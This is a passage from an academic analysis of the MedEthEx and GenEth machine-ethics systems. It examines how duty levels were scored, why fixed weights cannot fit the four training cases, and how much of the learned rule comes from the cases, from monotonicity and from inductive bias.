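Three of the four patients refuse because of beliefs their doctors think are false or unfounded. The rumours about the medicine are untrue, the cancer is real, and the surgery would probably transform the fourth patient's life. The first patient's doctor may be just as sure that no god forbids antibiotics, yet only the first patient's refusal counts as fully autonomous. There are respectable reasons for this, since a person's religion, unlike a rumour, is usually a settled part of who he is. But these reasons are moral, and the ethicist applied them while filling in the levels.

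They also determine whether the doctor accepts a refusal that will probably kill the patient. If the ethicist had judged the religious refusal to be less than fully autonomous and entered +1 instead of +2, the finished program would tell the doctor to try again. It does this for any refusal that isn't fully autonomous when harm is expected.

Applying the definition of autonomy requires more judgements of this kind. For example, a decision is not fully autonomous if it rests on an irrational fear or on values that will probably change. If a patient refuses an injection because needles terrify her, someone has to decide whether her terror is irrational or merely strong, and whether such strong feelings are part of who she is or interfere with her choice. MedEthEx receives only the resulting number, +1 or +2.

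The levels for non-maleficence involve a more controversial choice. A doctor who accepts the first patient's refusal does nothing to him, and the infection kills him. MedEthEx scores this as −2, the level for an action that will probably *cause* severe harm. Philosophers who think that letting someone die differs from killing him would probably enter 0 there and record the loss under beneficence instead. Anderson and colleagues rely on something like that distinction when they hold that non-maleficence is stronger than beneficence because it is wrong to kill one person to save five. But if letting people die violates non-maleficence, as it does on the scale for this dilemma, then refusing to kill the one also violates it, once for each of the five who die.

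Case 3 has a related problem. Anderson and colleagues count the patient's earlier death as a harm and the loss of "a somewhat longer life" as a missed benefit, though these look like the same few months described twice. If the ethicist had recorded the months only as a moderate benefit, case 3 would have had the same levels as case 2 but the opposite verdict, and no rule about these three duties could have fitted both. The ethicist could have avoided the conflict by recording the months only as a harm, or by calling them a significant benefit. Each option is defensible, but someone has to choose one before the program has consistent cases to learn from.

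### Why no fixed weights fit the four cases

MedEthEx does not learn a weight for each duty. W.D. chose actions by a weighted sum of their duty levels, but the team that built MedEthEx gave up this approach. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture the relations between the duties, and refer to their earlier work for the reason. The four training cases prove them right, at least on the scale they use.

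The proof needs only the differentials. Let *A* be how much higher accepting scores than trying again on autonomy. Let *N* and *B* be how much higher trying again scores than accepting on non-maleficence and beneficence, respectively.

| Case | *A* | *N* | *B* | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Accept |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Accept |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Try again |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Try again |

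Now suppose that there are fixed weights *a*, *n* and *b* for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. Accepting is then preferable when *aA* is greater than *nN* + *bB*, and trying again is preferable when it is smaller. The four verdicts require the following:

- Case 1: 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*
- Case 2: 2*a* > 2*b*, so *a* > *b*
- Case 3: 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *n* + *b* > *a*
- Case 4: 4*b* > 2*a*, so 2*b* > *a*

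Cases 2 and 4 place *a* between *b* and 2*b*, which requires *b*, and therefore *a*, to be positive. But case 3 implies that 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*, and case 1 implies that 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Together they give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is true only if *a* is negative, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

No fixed weights fit both case 1 and case 3. In case 3, some harm and some loss of benefit together outweigh an autonomy lead of 2. Case 1 has twice as much of both, so the autonomy lead there would have to be more than 4 to outweigh them. The lead is only 3, yet the doctor should accept the refusal.

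Small corrections to the levels do not remove the contradiction. If the lost months in case 3 count only as a harm, that case requires *n* > *a*, and 4*n* + 4*b* is still greater than 4*a* because *b* is positive. Challenging a fully autonomous decision is arguably worse than challenging a confused one, so trying again could be given a level of −2 in case 1. This raises the autonomy lead to 4, which is still just too small.

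### What this means for W.D.

The proof also bears on how to classify W.D., because that depended on where its weights came from. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the program under optimisation, but *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of work that uses logic to represent moral reasoning, reports that the Andersons implemented it through inductive logic programming. That sounds like a confusion with MedEthEx. The Andersons introduced inductive logic programming because they thought weights were inadequate, and they use it to produce clauses, which are sets of minimum differentials.

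W.D. is top-down in origin if a designer chose its weights by hand, and a hybrid if some procedure adjusted them to fit judged cases. This distinction makes little difference for the treatment dilemma. A program that adds up weighted levels cannot reproduce the four verdicts on the Andersons' scale with any set of weights, and training on the verdicts could change only the weights.

The Andersons had other reasons for preferring logical rules. They did not know how duties relate to one another, for example whether the relation is transitive (if one duty outweighs a second, and the second outweighs a third, then the first outweighs the third), or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others. They wanted a language for rules that would leave these questions open. They also wanted to check automatically that a rule was consistent across all cases, and to add background knowledge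 easily.

### A different scale makes addition work

The proof depends on the numbers in the table, which the designers chose, so it does not rule out that duties combine by addition. The ethicist says only that a duty is "somewhat" or "very" violated. This does not imply that severe harm is exactly twice as bad as some harm, or that accepting a fully autonomous refusal has an autonomy lead exactly one and a half times as large as accepting a doubtful one.

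Suppose the designers had kept every description of every case and written down different numbers:

- harm from accepting the refusal: 0 for none, 3 for some, 4 for severe;
- benefit lost by accepting it: 0 for none, 1 for some, 3 for a lot;
- autonomy: 2 if the decision is not fully autonomous, 9 if it is.

The doctor should try again when harm plus lost benefit is greater than autonomy. The possible totals for harm and lost benefit are these:

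| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | A lot of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Some harm** | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **Severe harm** | 4 | 5 | 7 |

When the decision is not fully autonomous, the doctor compares the total with 2. Seven of the nine totals are greater, namely the six with any harm and the one with no harm but a lot of benefit lost. When the decision is fully autonomous, the doctor compares the total with 9, and none is greater. Simple addition, with equal weights for the three duties, therefore gives the same verdicts as MedEthEx's learned rule in all 18 cases.

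Only the numbers for autonomy have to change. Suppose harm and benefit keep their original differentials of 0, 2 and 4, with weights *n* and *b*, and that respecting a less than fully autonomous decision is worth some amount *s*. Under the learned rule, some harm outweighs *s*, so 2*n* > *s*, and a large loss of benefit also outweighs it, so 4*b* > *s*. Respect for a fully autonomous decision has to outweigh severe harm and a large loss of benefit together. These come to 4*n* + 4*b*, which is more than 2*s* + *s*. A fully autonomous decision must therefore count for more than three times as much as a less than fully autonomous one, whereas on the Andersons' scale the ratio is 3 to 2.

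Adding a constant to the formula, which the proof did not allow for, would have the same effect while keeping the original scale. Under the new formula, the doctor should accept the refusal when 8*A* − 1.5*N* − *B* is greater than 13.5. This also gives the right answer in all 18 cases, because subtracting 13.5 from 8*A* leaves 2.5 for a doubtful decision and 10.5 for a fully autonomous one. The constant in effect recodes autonomy. MedEthEx could not have learned it, because its rule compares any two actions only by their differentials and cannot favour one for being called "try again".

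The claim that weights cannot express how these duties relate is therefore true of a scale with these particular steps, but we learn less from it about the duties themselves. The four verdicts seem to treat full autonomy as far more important than partial autonomy. Adding up the weighted values works if the scale reflects that gap; otherwise the learned rule has to compensate.

The new numbers fit because they were chosen with the 18 verdicts in view. A designer who had never seen a verdict would have had no reason to prefer 9 to 3. But a program could also choose the numbers, by treating each level of each duty as a separate item and learning its score from the cases. Statisticians often treat answers such as "somewhat" and "very" in this way. The program would then learn the scores instead of receiving them as input, although it would need more verdicts to determine the additional numbers.

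The Andersons' clauses have an advantage here. A clause only sets minimum differentials, and within this dilemma each differential stands for one description, such as "severe harm". A rule built from clauses therefore depends on the order of the levels but not on the size of the steps between them. Severe harm could be worth 4 or 400, provided that it ranks above "some harm". This is a better argument for clauses than the claim that weights could never have worked.

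Recoding cannot turn every set of verdicts into a sum. Suppose the prospect of harm were a reason to try again when a patient's refusal was doubtful, but a reason to accept the refusal when it was fully autonomous. As the prospect of harm grew, its score would have to rise for the first patient and fall for the second, which no single set of scores could do. The 18 cases contain no such reversal, so they give no evidence that the duties interact in a way that a sum with suitable scores could not represent.

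### Does one person's autonomy have to outweigh thousands of benefits?

Hooker and Kim accept that a machine should protect individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit, but they doubt that scoring autonomy can achieve this. In their example, a company's manager is unjustly accused of fraud. By testifying falsely against her, the company could send her to prison, satisfy the media and raise its share price, to the benefit of 10,000 people. If each of them counts for 1, the benefits total 10,000, so violating the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 to prevent the false testimony. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

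This is a good objection to a program that adds up benefits without limit, as Jeremy adds up pleasures, but MedEthEx does not do that. Anderson and colleagues set each level by how many people the act affects, how intensely and for how long, and the levels stop at 2. Ten thousand shareholders can raise the company's level for beneficence to +2 but no further. MedEthEx's learned rule does not add up the levels either. One of its clauses makes an action preferable if it leads by at least 3 on autonomy, whatever the levels for the other duties. If framing the manager scores −2 for autonomy and leaving her alone scores +1 or more, the company should leave her alone, and nobody has to enter −10,001 to outweigh the benefit to shareholders.

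However, a scale that stops at 2 gives the same score to a benefit to many people and a benefit to many more, once both reach the top. Most people think such differences sometimes matter, for instance when health officials consider holding one traveller in quarantine to protect a town. The protection also disappears if someone scores the violation as less serious, because an autonomy lead of 2 does not satisfy that clause. So the answer to Hooker and Kim's example depends on how serious the scorer judges the violation to be.

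They would prefer not to put autonomy on a scale. In their system, an action must first pass a test of whether it respects everyone's autonomy. Total benefit then decides only among the actions that pass, so the number of shareholders makes no difference. This test needs a precise account of what violates someone's autonomy, and theirs differs sharply from the Andersons'.

### Who decides when an act violates autonomy?

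One standard objection to top-down systems is that general moral terms are hard to apply to particular situations. Duty-weighting systems do not avoid this objection, because their learning programs work on levels that someone has to assign by applying those terms. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that getting the necessary data is a problem for artificial intelligence in general and for their own project. This is one reason they began with an adviser, which can ask its user for the information. Duty-weighting systems are typical of the field in depending on people for this. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the systems they surveyed process their input automatically.

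Asking a user works well enough when everyone agrees on what the terms mean, but people disagree about what autonomy means. Hooker and Kim consider an eldercare robot case in which a doctor has prescribed a medicine that would make a patient a little more comfortable, but the patient does not want to take it at the prescribed time. The Andersons hold that the robot should not notify the overseer, because the small benefit does not justify violating the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim deny that there is any violation. The only support they can find for the Andersons' view is the opinion of two biomedical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

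On Hooker and Kim's account, people act on plans of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and an act violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with such a plan. Suppose you plan to cross a road to catch a bus as soon as no cars are coming. Someone who drags you back violates your autonomy if the road is empty, but not if a car is coming that you haven't noticed, because you planned to cross only when no cars were coming. The patient may well prefer that nobody tells the overseer, but that is a preference rather than a plan, and telling the overseer does not stop the patient from doing anything.

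The case would be different if a report led the institution to withdraw privileges that the patient planned to use. Even then, Hooker and Kim see no violation if the patient gave informed consent to this arrangement on entering the institution and had realistic alternatives to consenting. That earlier consent might settle the case, but MedEthEx's levels for autonomy record only what the professional does now and how autonomous the present refusal is.

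The same account would change MedEthEx's own cases, although Hooker and Kim do not discuss them. A patient who listens to a doctor's arguments again can still refuse. If another conversation does not interfere with any plan, trying again does not violate autonomy, and its autonomy level of −1 in every case is a mistake. The two actions would then be equal on autonomy, so only harm and benefit would decide between them, and the doctor should try again with all four patients, including the one whose religion forbids medicine. This reversal comes from interpreting one word in the questionnaire differently, without changing the learning algorithm.

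The Andersons could answer that patients depend on their doctors, and that repeated persuasion can wear a sick person down without removing the option to refuse. Hooker and Kim would count suppressing someone's rational faculties as interference, so they would have to say at what point persuasion does this. They do not analyse interference, assuming the concept is clear enough for practical purposes. They also leave a human programmer to work out what people's plans are and apply the tests, and say that this calls for human judgement only about facts. But whether a determined doctor's third conversation with a tired patient interferes with her plans does not look like a purely factual question.

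## How much of the learned rule comes from the cases

Once an ethicist has scored the training cases and given a verdict on each, the program works out a rule. This rule more plausibly comes from the cases than the duties or the levels do, and we can check whether it does in MedEthEx because its dilemma has only 18 possible cases, each with two possible verdicts. We can count every set of verdicts that a program might have learned and see what ruled out all but one.

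### How the program learns

Each clause of a learned rule sets a minimum differential for every duty, and one action is preferable to another if it meets every minimum in at least one clause. If a duty's minimum is the lowest value on the scale, the duty has no effect on whether the clause is satisfied.

Every judged case gives the program two examples. If accepting a refusal is judged preferable to trying again, the two actions in that order form a positive example, and in reverse order they form a negative one.

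Anderson and Anderson set out the procedure for GenEth, and MedEthEx learned in much the same way:

1. Start with one clause that has every minimum at its lowest value. This rule prefers every action to every other, so it covers all the positive examples and all the negative ones too.
2. Raise the minimums until the clause covers no negative example.
3. If some positive examples are now uncovered, add another clause with its minimums at their lowest. Raise them until the clause covers no negative example but still covers at least one of the remaining positive ones.
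4. Repeat step 3 until every positive example is covered.

In GenEth's first driving case, a driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The right action scores 2 higher than the wrong one on autonomy, and the two don't otherwise differ. The negative example is the same comparison reversed, so its difference on autonomy is −2. GenEth raises the minimum difference allowed on autonomy from −2 to −1, and stops there because that excludes the negative example. After this one case, the rule prefers any action that doesn't trail by 2 on autonomy.

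Case 2, in which the driver weaves in and out of the lane, contradicts this rule, because taking control is right even though it scores 2 lower on autonomy. GenEth then produces a rule with two clauses, under which an action is preferable if it scores no more than 1 lower on both staying in lane and autonomy, or if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane. Case 3, the drive to hospital, adds two duties to the list but doesn't change the rule, because the two clauses already give the right answer.

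The program never raises a minimum further than the negative examples require, so each clause covers far more than the case that prompted it. Anderson and colleagues admit that this can be "somewhat speculative". They reason that if a clause covers no known negative example, we can assume everything it covers is positive until a new case shows otherwise.

### MedEthEx's four clauses

MedEthEx learned one clause from each of its four training cases. In the table, "any" means that the clause sets no effective minimum.

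| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Effect in the treatment dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 | Accept every fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Accept if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
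| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a lot of benefit is at stake |

In each of the 18 cases, exactly one of the two actions satisfies a clause, so for this dilemma the rule always gives an answer and never contradicts itself.

Under Anderson and colleagues' whole rule, a professional should question a refusal that falls short of full autonomy whenever accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or violate beneficence severely. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, their 2009 article for a general audience, Anderson and Anderson say that this principle was implicit in ethicists' judgements, but that they believe nobody had stated it before. They also say that four correct answers were enough for the program to find a principle that gives the correct answer in the other 14 cases.

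Four yes-or-no verdicts cannot determine 14 others by themselves, so the learned rule must also depend on something else.

### What the program assumes before any case

The program requires that any two patients with the same scores get the same verdict, however else they differ. So there are 18 verdicts to find, rather than one for every patient who refuses a treatment.

It also assumes monotonicity, which means that satisfying a duty more never makes an action worse. Anderson and colleagues call a version of this a "commonsense inference". If an action is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any other case where its differentials are all at least as high. The program needs no separate line for this, because each clause sets only minimums, and an action that meets them still meets them when it satisfies a duty more.

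Cases cannot overturn this assumption. Suppose an ethicist held that a doctor should challenge a religious refusal when some harm and some benefit are at stake, but accept the refusal when the stakes are severe. Any clause that covered the challenge in the milder case would also cover it in the severe one, so no list of clauses could fit both verdicts. The ethicist would have to change a verdict, a level or the list of duties.

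Lastly, the program favors clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues call this a bias of their particular implementation and note that other sets of clauses would also cover all the positive cases.

### Counting the possible patterns

A pattern is a set of verdicts, one for each of the 18 cases. Each verdict is either "accept" or "try again", so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible patterns. We can measure what each assumption or case contributes by how much it reduces this number. Each halving takes one bit of information, so singling out one pattern takes 18 bits.

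Monotonicity removes nearly all of them. If the doctor should try again in one case, the doctor should also try again in any case with more harm or more benefit at stake, or with a less autonomous refusal, other things being equal. To count the patterns that obey this, picture the 18 cases as cells in a box measuring 2 × 3 × 3. The case with the strongest reasons to try again is in one corner, and each "try again" verdict is a cube in the corresponding cell. Monotonicity then means that the cubes form a stack against that corner with no gaps. The mathematician Percy MacMahon found a formula for the number of such stacks, which for this box is

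∏ (i + j + 1) / (i + j − 1) = 1,512,000 / 8,640 = 175,

where *i* and *j* each run from 1 to 3. Direct enumeration gives the same number.

Monotonicity also rules out some patterns when we compare the two actions within a single case. If neither harm nor benefit is at stake, accepting the refusal is better on autonomy and equal on everything else, so trying again cannot be preferable. Twenty of the 175 patterns make trying again preferable in such cases, at least when the refusal is not fully autonomous. Removing them leaves 155.

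The four training cases then reduce the 155 to three.

| What reduces the number | Patterns left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity between cases | 175 | 10.5 |
| Monotonicity between the two actions | 155 | 0.2 |
| Case 1: religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic, accept | 19 | 3.0 |
| Case 2: refusal of symptom relief because of a rumour, accept | 16 | 0.2 |
| Case 3: refusal of chemotherapy by a patient in denial, try again | 6 | 1.4 |
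| Case 4: refusal of facial surgery by a depressed patient, try again | 3 | 1.0 |
| Preference for constraining few duties | 1 | 1.6 |

Monotonicity accounts for about 10.7 of the 18 bits (roughly 60%), the cases account for about 5.7 (32%), and the algorithm's preference accounts for about 1.6 (9%).

More than half of what the cases contribute comes from case 1. Its stakes are the gravest the scale allows, so if the doctor should accept that refusal, monotonicity implies that the doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal, which settles nine cases. This result does not depend on counting case 1 first, since the other three cases alone would leave 39 patterns, whereas all four leave three. The verdict in case 1 also depends on scoring a religious conviction as fully autonomous, so half of the rule's answers depend on a single contestable level.

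The count also makes MedEthEx's success on the 14 untrained cases less surprising. Twelve of those verdicts follow from the training cases by monotonicity alone, so any monotonic learner would have reached them. The program needed more than the training cases and monotonicity to reach the other two.

### How much the count can tell us

The shares depend on the order of counting. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a measure that starts with the data. They consider all the hypotheses that fit the training examples and ask what fraction of them also do well on new examples. The smaller that fraction, the more information has to come from inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit the same cases. (Formally, the amount is minus the logarithm of the fraction.)

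On this measure, the cases contribute less. Four verdicts fix four of the 18 answers and leave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, only one of which matches all the answers the Andersons regard as correct. The cases therefore supply 4 bits, and inductive bias has to supply the other 14. If we allowed up to one mistake in the 14 untrained cases, 15 patterns would be acceptable and the bias required would fall to about 10 bits.

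The cases supply 5.7 bits in one order and 4 in the other because some of the information comes only from combining the verdicts with monotonicity. We can infer something about eight other cases from the antibiotic verdict only if we accept monotonicity, and without that verdict we can infer nothing about religious refusals in particular from monotonicity. Crediting the extra 1.7 bits to either the verdicts or monotonicity is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

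A more serious difficulty is that both counts treat all 262,144 patterns as equally likely. Most are absurd. A doctor who followed them would accept one refusal and challenge the next for no discernible reason, and no ethicist would have considered them. Boopathy and colleagues explicitly adopt a uniform distribution, while *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) defines the amount of bias relative to a chosen distribution over hypotheses. If that distribution gave the absurd patterns almost no weight, much less of the learned rule would be attributed to monotonicity.

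The Andersons could fairly use this point. Choosing one of the 155 patterns that respect monotonicity takes only about 7.3 bits, and the cases supply 5.7 of them. So the cases supply more than three-quarters of the information needed for someone who already accepts Ross's picture of duties, but a third or less for someone who doubts it.

Neither figure includes the choice of duties or the meaning of the levels, because those choices determined what the 18 cases were. The count also leaves out rules that sometimes give no answer. Bits do not measure moral importance, since eliminating a thousand silly patterns takes about 10 bits while choosing between two serious moral views takes only one.

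### Does the rule support Ross's ranking?

Anderson and colleagues claim that the learned rule supports Ross's insight that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The rule does treat the two duties differently when a refusal is not fully autonomous. Any harm is then enough to justify trying again, but a loss of benefit has to be large.

The training cases do not establish this difference. The next table shows what the cases and monotonicity together imply for refusals that are not fully autonomous, without the preference for simple clauses.

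| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit at stake | A lot of benefit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| **Some harm** | Open | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Open | Try again | Try again |

Both open cases involve harm without any loss of benefit, which no training case covers. The three surviving patterns fill them in differently:

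- If the doctor should try again in both, some harm is a sufficient reason by itself but some benefit is not. Non-maleficence then ranks above beneficence, as in MedEthEx's rule.
- If the doctor should accept the refusal when some harm is at stake and try again when the harm is severe, the table is symmetrical and the two duties rank equally.
- If the doctor should accept the refusal in both, a lot of benefit is a sufficient reason but even severe harm is not, and beneficence ranks above non-maleficence.

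The four verdicts are compatible with Ross's ranking, with a tie and with the opposite ranking. MedEthEx arrived at Ross's ranking because of how it built clause 3. To cover case 3 without also covering the reverse of case 2, the clause had to require a lead on non-maleficence. To exclude the reverse of case 1, it had to limit how far an action could trail on autonomy. The examples did not require a minimum for beneficence, so MedEthEx set none, and the clause covered both open cases. A clause that also required a lead of 1 on beneficence would have fitted the examples equally well and left the two cases undecided.

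The pattern that ranks beneficence higher is implausible, because under it a doctor would immediately give up on a confused patient who faced severe harm. A tie is much more defensible. For example, a patient might refuse a cream because of an untrue rumour, when the cream would only stop a mild rash from spreading. If the doctor in case 2 should accept a refusal based on a similar rumour because so little good is at stake, one might well say that the doctor should accept this refusal too, because so little harm is at stake. An ethicist who already agrees with Ross may think the doctor should try again, but would be using Ross's ranking to reach that verdict.

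The Andersons treat the answers in the two open cases as correct, like the other 12, but do not say who judged those two. Anderson and colleagues drew on Buchanan and Brock and on their own project's ethicist, whose views, they say, "reflect a general consensus". In the 2009 article, Anderson and Anderson say they took the correct answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases and believe bioethicists agree on them. That article describes one of the 14 cases, a religious refusal of an antibiotic that would prevent mild complications, but the answer to that case already follows from the verdict on the life-saving antibiotic. Neither article describes a patient who faces harm without losing any benefit.

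If Buchanan and Brock, or the project's ethicist, judged such a patient, their judgement supports Ross's ranking, and the program's agreement adds no further support. If nobody did, the ranking is based on the program's preference for short clauses.

Changing one case slightly would have avoided the problem. Suppose the ethicist had replaced case 3 with a doubtful refusal that put some harm but no benefit at stake, and had judged that the doctor should try again. Monotonicity would then have extended that verdict to every doubtful refusal involving harm, and the four cases would have settled all 18 verdicts without the algorithm.

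Case 3 could have been that case if the team had not counted the patient's lost months twice. If they had recorded the months only as a harm, one pattern would have survived instead of three, and the rule would have ranked non-maleficence higher because of the verdicts. If they had recorded them only as a large loss of benefit, case 3 would have had the same levels as case 4, and six patterns would have survived. How far the cases support Ross therefore depends on how the team recorded those months.

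Even if the verdicts were right, they would be weak evidence for a general ranking, because "some harm" and "some benefit" are not amounts on a common scale. The harm in case 3 is an earlier death, while the benefit in case 2 is relief from the symptoms of a passing virus. If a doctor should press harder in case 3 than in case 2, that may simply be because more is at stake.

In 2009 the Andersons also went further than Ross, describing his insight as the view that it is worse to cause harm *or allow harm* than not to help. The doctor in this dilemma could only allow harm, by accepting a patient's refusal, so the rule could not have supported a claim about causing harm.

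### Every learner needs a bias

A computer scientist would point out that all learning programs depend on assumptions that do not come from their examples, so MedEthEx's reliance on such assumptions does not show, as a critic might conclude, that it is really a moral theory with four cases added for appearance. Tom Mitchell made the point about learning programs in 1980, when he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote in a survey of the subject.

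MedEthEx illustrates why bias is unavoidable. Without monotonicity and the preference for short clauses, 16,384 patterns fit the four verdicts. In any untrained case, half of these patterns give "accept" and the other half "try again". A learner without bias could repeat the four verdicts it was given but would have no reason to prefer either answer in any other case. Boopathy and colleagues cite the more general "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm can do well on every task.

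This is a good reply to anyone who complains only that the program has assumptions. A neural network such as Guarini's has them too, and they are usually harder to find. Anyone who says the program is a theory in disguise therefore has to show that its assumptions are moral. We can examine them one at a time, asking whether defending each one would require moral reasons and whether a different assumption would have changed what the doctor should do.

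The demand for like verdicts is fairly neutral between moral theories. It has moral content, since it forbids a doctor to treat two patients differently when there is no relevant difference between them, but utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Ross all accept it. They disagree about which differences are relevant, and that disagreement concerns the duties and levels rather than the learning algorithm.

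Monotonicity is a more substantial moral assumption, though it sounds like plain logic. Statisticians have long used it outside ethics because models that respect known trends tend to predict better. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) argue that designers can and should also use it to make models respect social norms and prima facie duties, citing Ross.

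Wang and Gupta's experiments show that learning programs do not always learn from data that better grades should not count against an applicant. They trained a neural network on 19,064 examples to predict which law students would pass the bar exam from their university grades and law school admission test scores. Among applicants with a test score of 15, the network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. A law school that used these predictions to choose students would have penalised some applicants for better grades. Wang and Gupta then trained another kind of model with and without two constraints that prevented higher grades or test scores from counting against anyone. Accuracy on new data barely changed, at 94.97% with the constraints and 94.89% without them.

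Wang and Gupta also explain that the same constraint can serve different purposes. A statistician who uses it to improve predictions would drop it if the predictions got worse, but someone who uses it to enforce an ethical principle may keep it even then, because the data may reflect unfair treatment. By that standard, monotonicity in MedEthEx is a moral assumption, since the Andersons do not treat it as a hypothesis to give up if the verdicts conflict with it.

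Monotonicity has moral content, because someone could reject it on moral grounds. Someone might think that doctors should correct a patient's mistakes about minor treatments, but that decisions about how to die are too personal for a doctor to press, even when the patient is somewhat confused. On that view, more severe harm can turn a reason to try again into a reason to stop. The view may be wrong, but it is coherent, and MedEthEx could not learn it from any number of cases scored on these three duties. More generally, anyone who holds that a feature can favour an act in one case and count against it in another must reject monotonicity.

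The comparison between the two actions also excludes a fairly natural position. A doctor might believe that every confused refusal deserves another conversation, even when nothing medical is at stake, because correcting a misunderstanding helps the patient choose autonomously. This position is one of the 20 patterns excluded before training. The assumption makes little difference here, because the verdict in case 2 would have eliminated all 20 anyway.

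The charge of disguised theory is correct that monotonicity is built in, but "disguised" is too strong. The Andersons say openly that they follow Ross, for whom a prima facie duty always counts in the same direction, so weighing such duties without monotonicity would be an odd way to implement his theory. They are less clear about this when they describe their method as nearly free of commitments. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) say that "to minimize bias" they commit themselves only to a scheme of features, degrees, and duties to minimise or maximise them. But their rules consist of minimum differentials on those duties, so the scheme includes monotonicity, the assumption that removed 262,000 of the 262,144 patterns in MedEthEx.

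The preference for constraining few duties, by contrast, isn't a moral principle, and a program learning rules about a non-moral subject could use it just as well. Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which affects how it searches among them. Here, monotonicity is representational and the preference for constraining few duties is procedural. The Andersons regard the resulting broad clauses as a merit. In their paper on GenEth, they object to decision trees, a rival method, partly because the rule they produce covers fewer cases outside the training set.

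Yet in MedEthEx this technical preference determined whether preventing harm outranks doing good. Although it contributed the fewest bits, it was the only step at which the program chose between serious moral views without a verdict or a moral reason to support the choice. If the ranking had come from a moral theory hidden in the program, the theory's author could at least have defended it.

A more cautious program could easily have avoided this by using the same four cases and the same monotonicity, but giving an answer only where every surviving pattern agrees. It would decide 16 of the 18 cases and report that the other two were open. Anderson and colleagues say that an adviser can pass difficult decisions on to its human user, although they mean dilemmas on which experts disagree. Here the program could have asked the experts about the two open cases before anyone used the rule. If they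 thought a doctor should try again when a doubtful refusal put some harm and no benefit at stake, that verdict would have settled both cases. If they thought the doctor should accept the refusal, the case with severe harm would have needed its own verdict.

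## The expert verdicts the system learns from

A duty-weighting system cannot check the ethicist's verdicts, so the rule it learns is trustworthy only if those verdicts are. Whichever action the ethicist marks as preferable becomes a positive example, and the program looks for a rule that fits it. If the ethicist had marked "try again" for the patient who refused the life-saving antibiotic, MedEthEx would have learned to challenge him.

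### Whose verdicts they are

Anderson and colleagues drew MedEthEx's verdicts from ten pages of *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book about making decisions for people who cannot make their own, and from the project's ethicist, presumably Susan Leigh Anderson, the only philosopher among the article's three authors. Anderson and colleagues don't say which source each verdict came from. The book is relevant to a dilemma about competent adults because Buchanan and Brock first have to work out when a patient is competent to decide.

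For GenEth, Anderson and Anderson ask for verdicts that ethicists agree on. The project's ethicist again seems to have entered them, since Anderson and Anderson write that this ethicist's agreement with the system on its training cases was "clearly to be expected".

### The circularity charge

The same few people supplied nearly everything the program worked with. They chose the duties from a textbook, decided what each level meant, scored the cases and gave the verdicts. A critic can therefore say that the program only reproduced the experts' own theory.

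The reasons that Anderson and colleagues give for their four verdicts make this charge hard to dismiss.

| Case | Reason for the verdict | What the program learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health-care workers must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, because patients should control what happens to their bodies | Accept every fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | The medicine would do too little good to justify trying again, even though the refusal is not fully autonomous | Accept if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake |
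| 3 | The refusal is not fully autonomous, will lead to some harm and will cost the patient some benefit | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
| 4 | So much improvement is at stake, and the refusal is not fully autonomous | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a lot of benefit is at stake |

Three of the four clauses do little more than restate the reasons in another notation. Only the third goes beyond its reason, by omitting the lost benefit, because the program selects for short clauses.

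Buchanan and Brock's book also defends the general view that the more harm a patient's choice threatens, the better able to decide the patient must be before others simply accept it. They are discussing when somebody else may take over the decision, whereas MedEthEx's doctor only considers whether to talk to the patient again. Still, the learned rule is much like theirs. The doctor accepts a doubtful refusal when little is at stake, but not when the patient faces harm.

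How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. For a hospital that already trusts these experts, it makes no difference that the rule reflects their view, and an explicit version that anyone can inspect may be useful. But Anderson and colleagues also treat the rule as evidence for Ross's ranking of non-maleficence above beneficence, and they say it gives credence to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. They had endorsed Ross's ranking earlier in the article, before describing any training. If the ranking influenced the levels or the verdicts, the rule cannot count as independent support for it.

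The Andersons could answer that the ethicist judged each case first and found the reasons afterwards. That is possible, and it would fit Ross's account of how we come to know our duties. But the verdicts would then rest on intuition, and we would need to know how reliable such intuitions are. If a verdict already follows from a principle, a rule that recovers the principle adds little. If it does not, much more depends on the ethicist's judgement about the case.

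### What would count as a surprise

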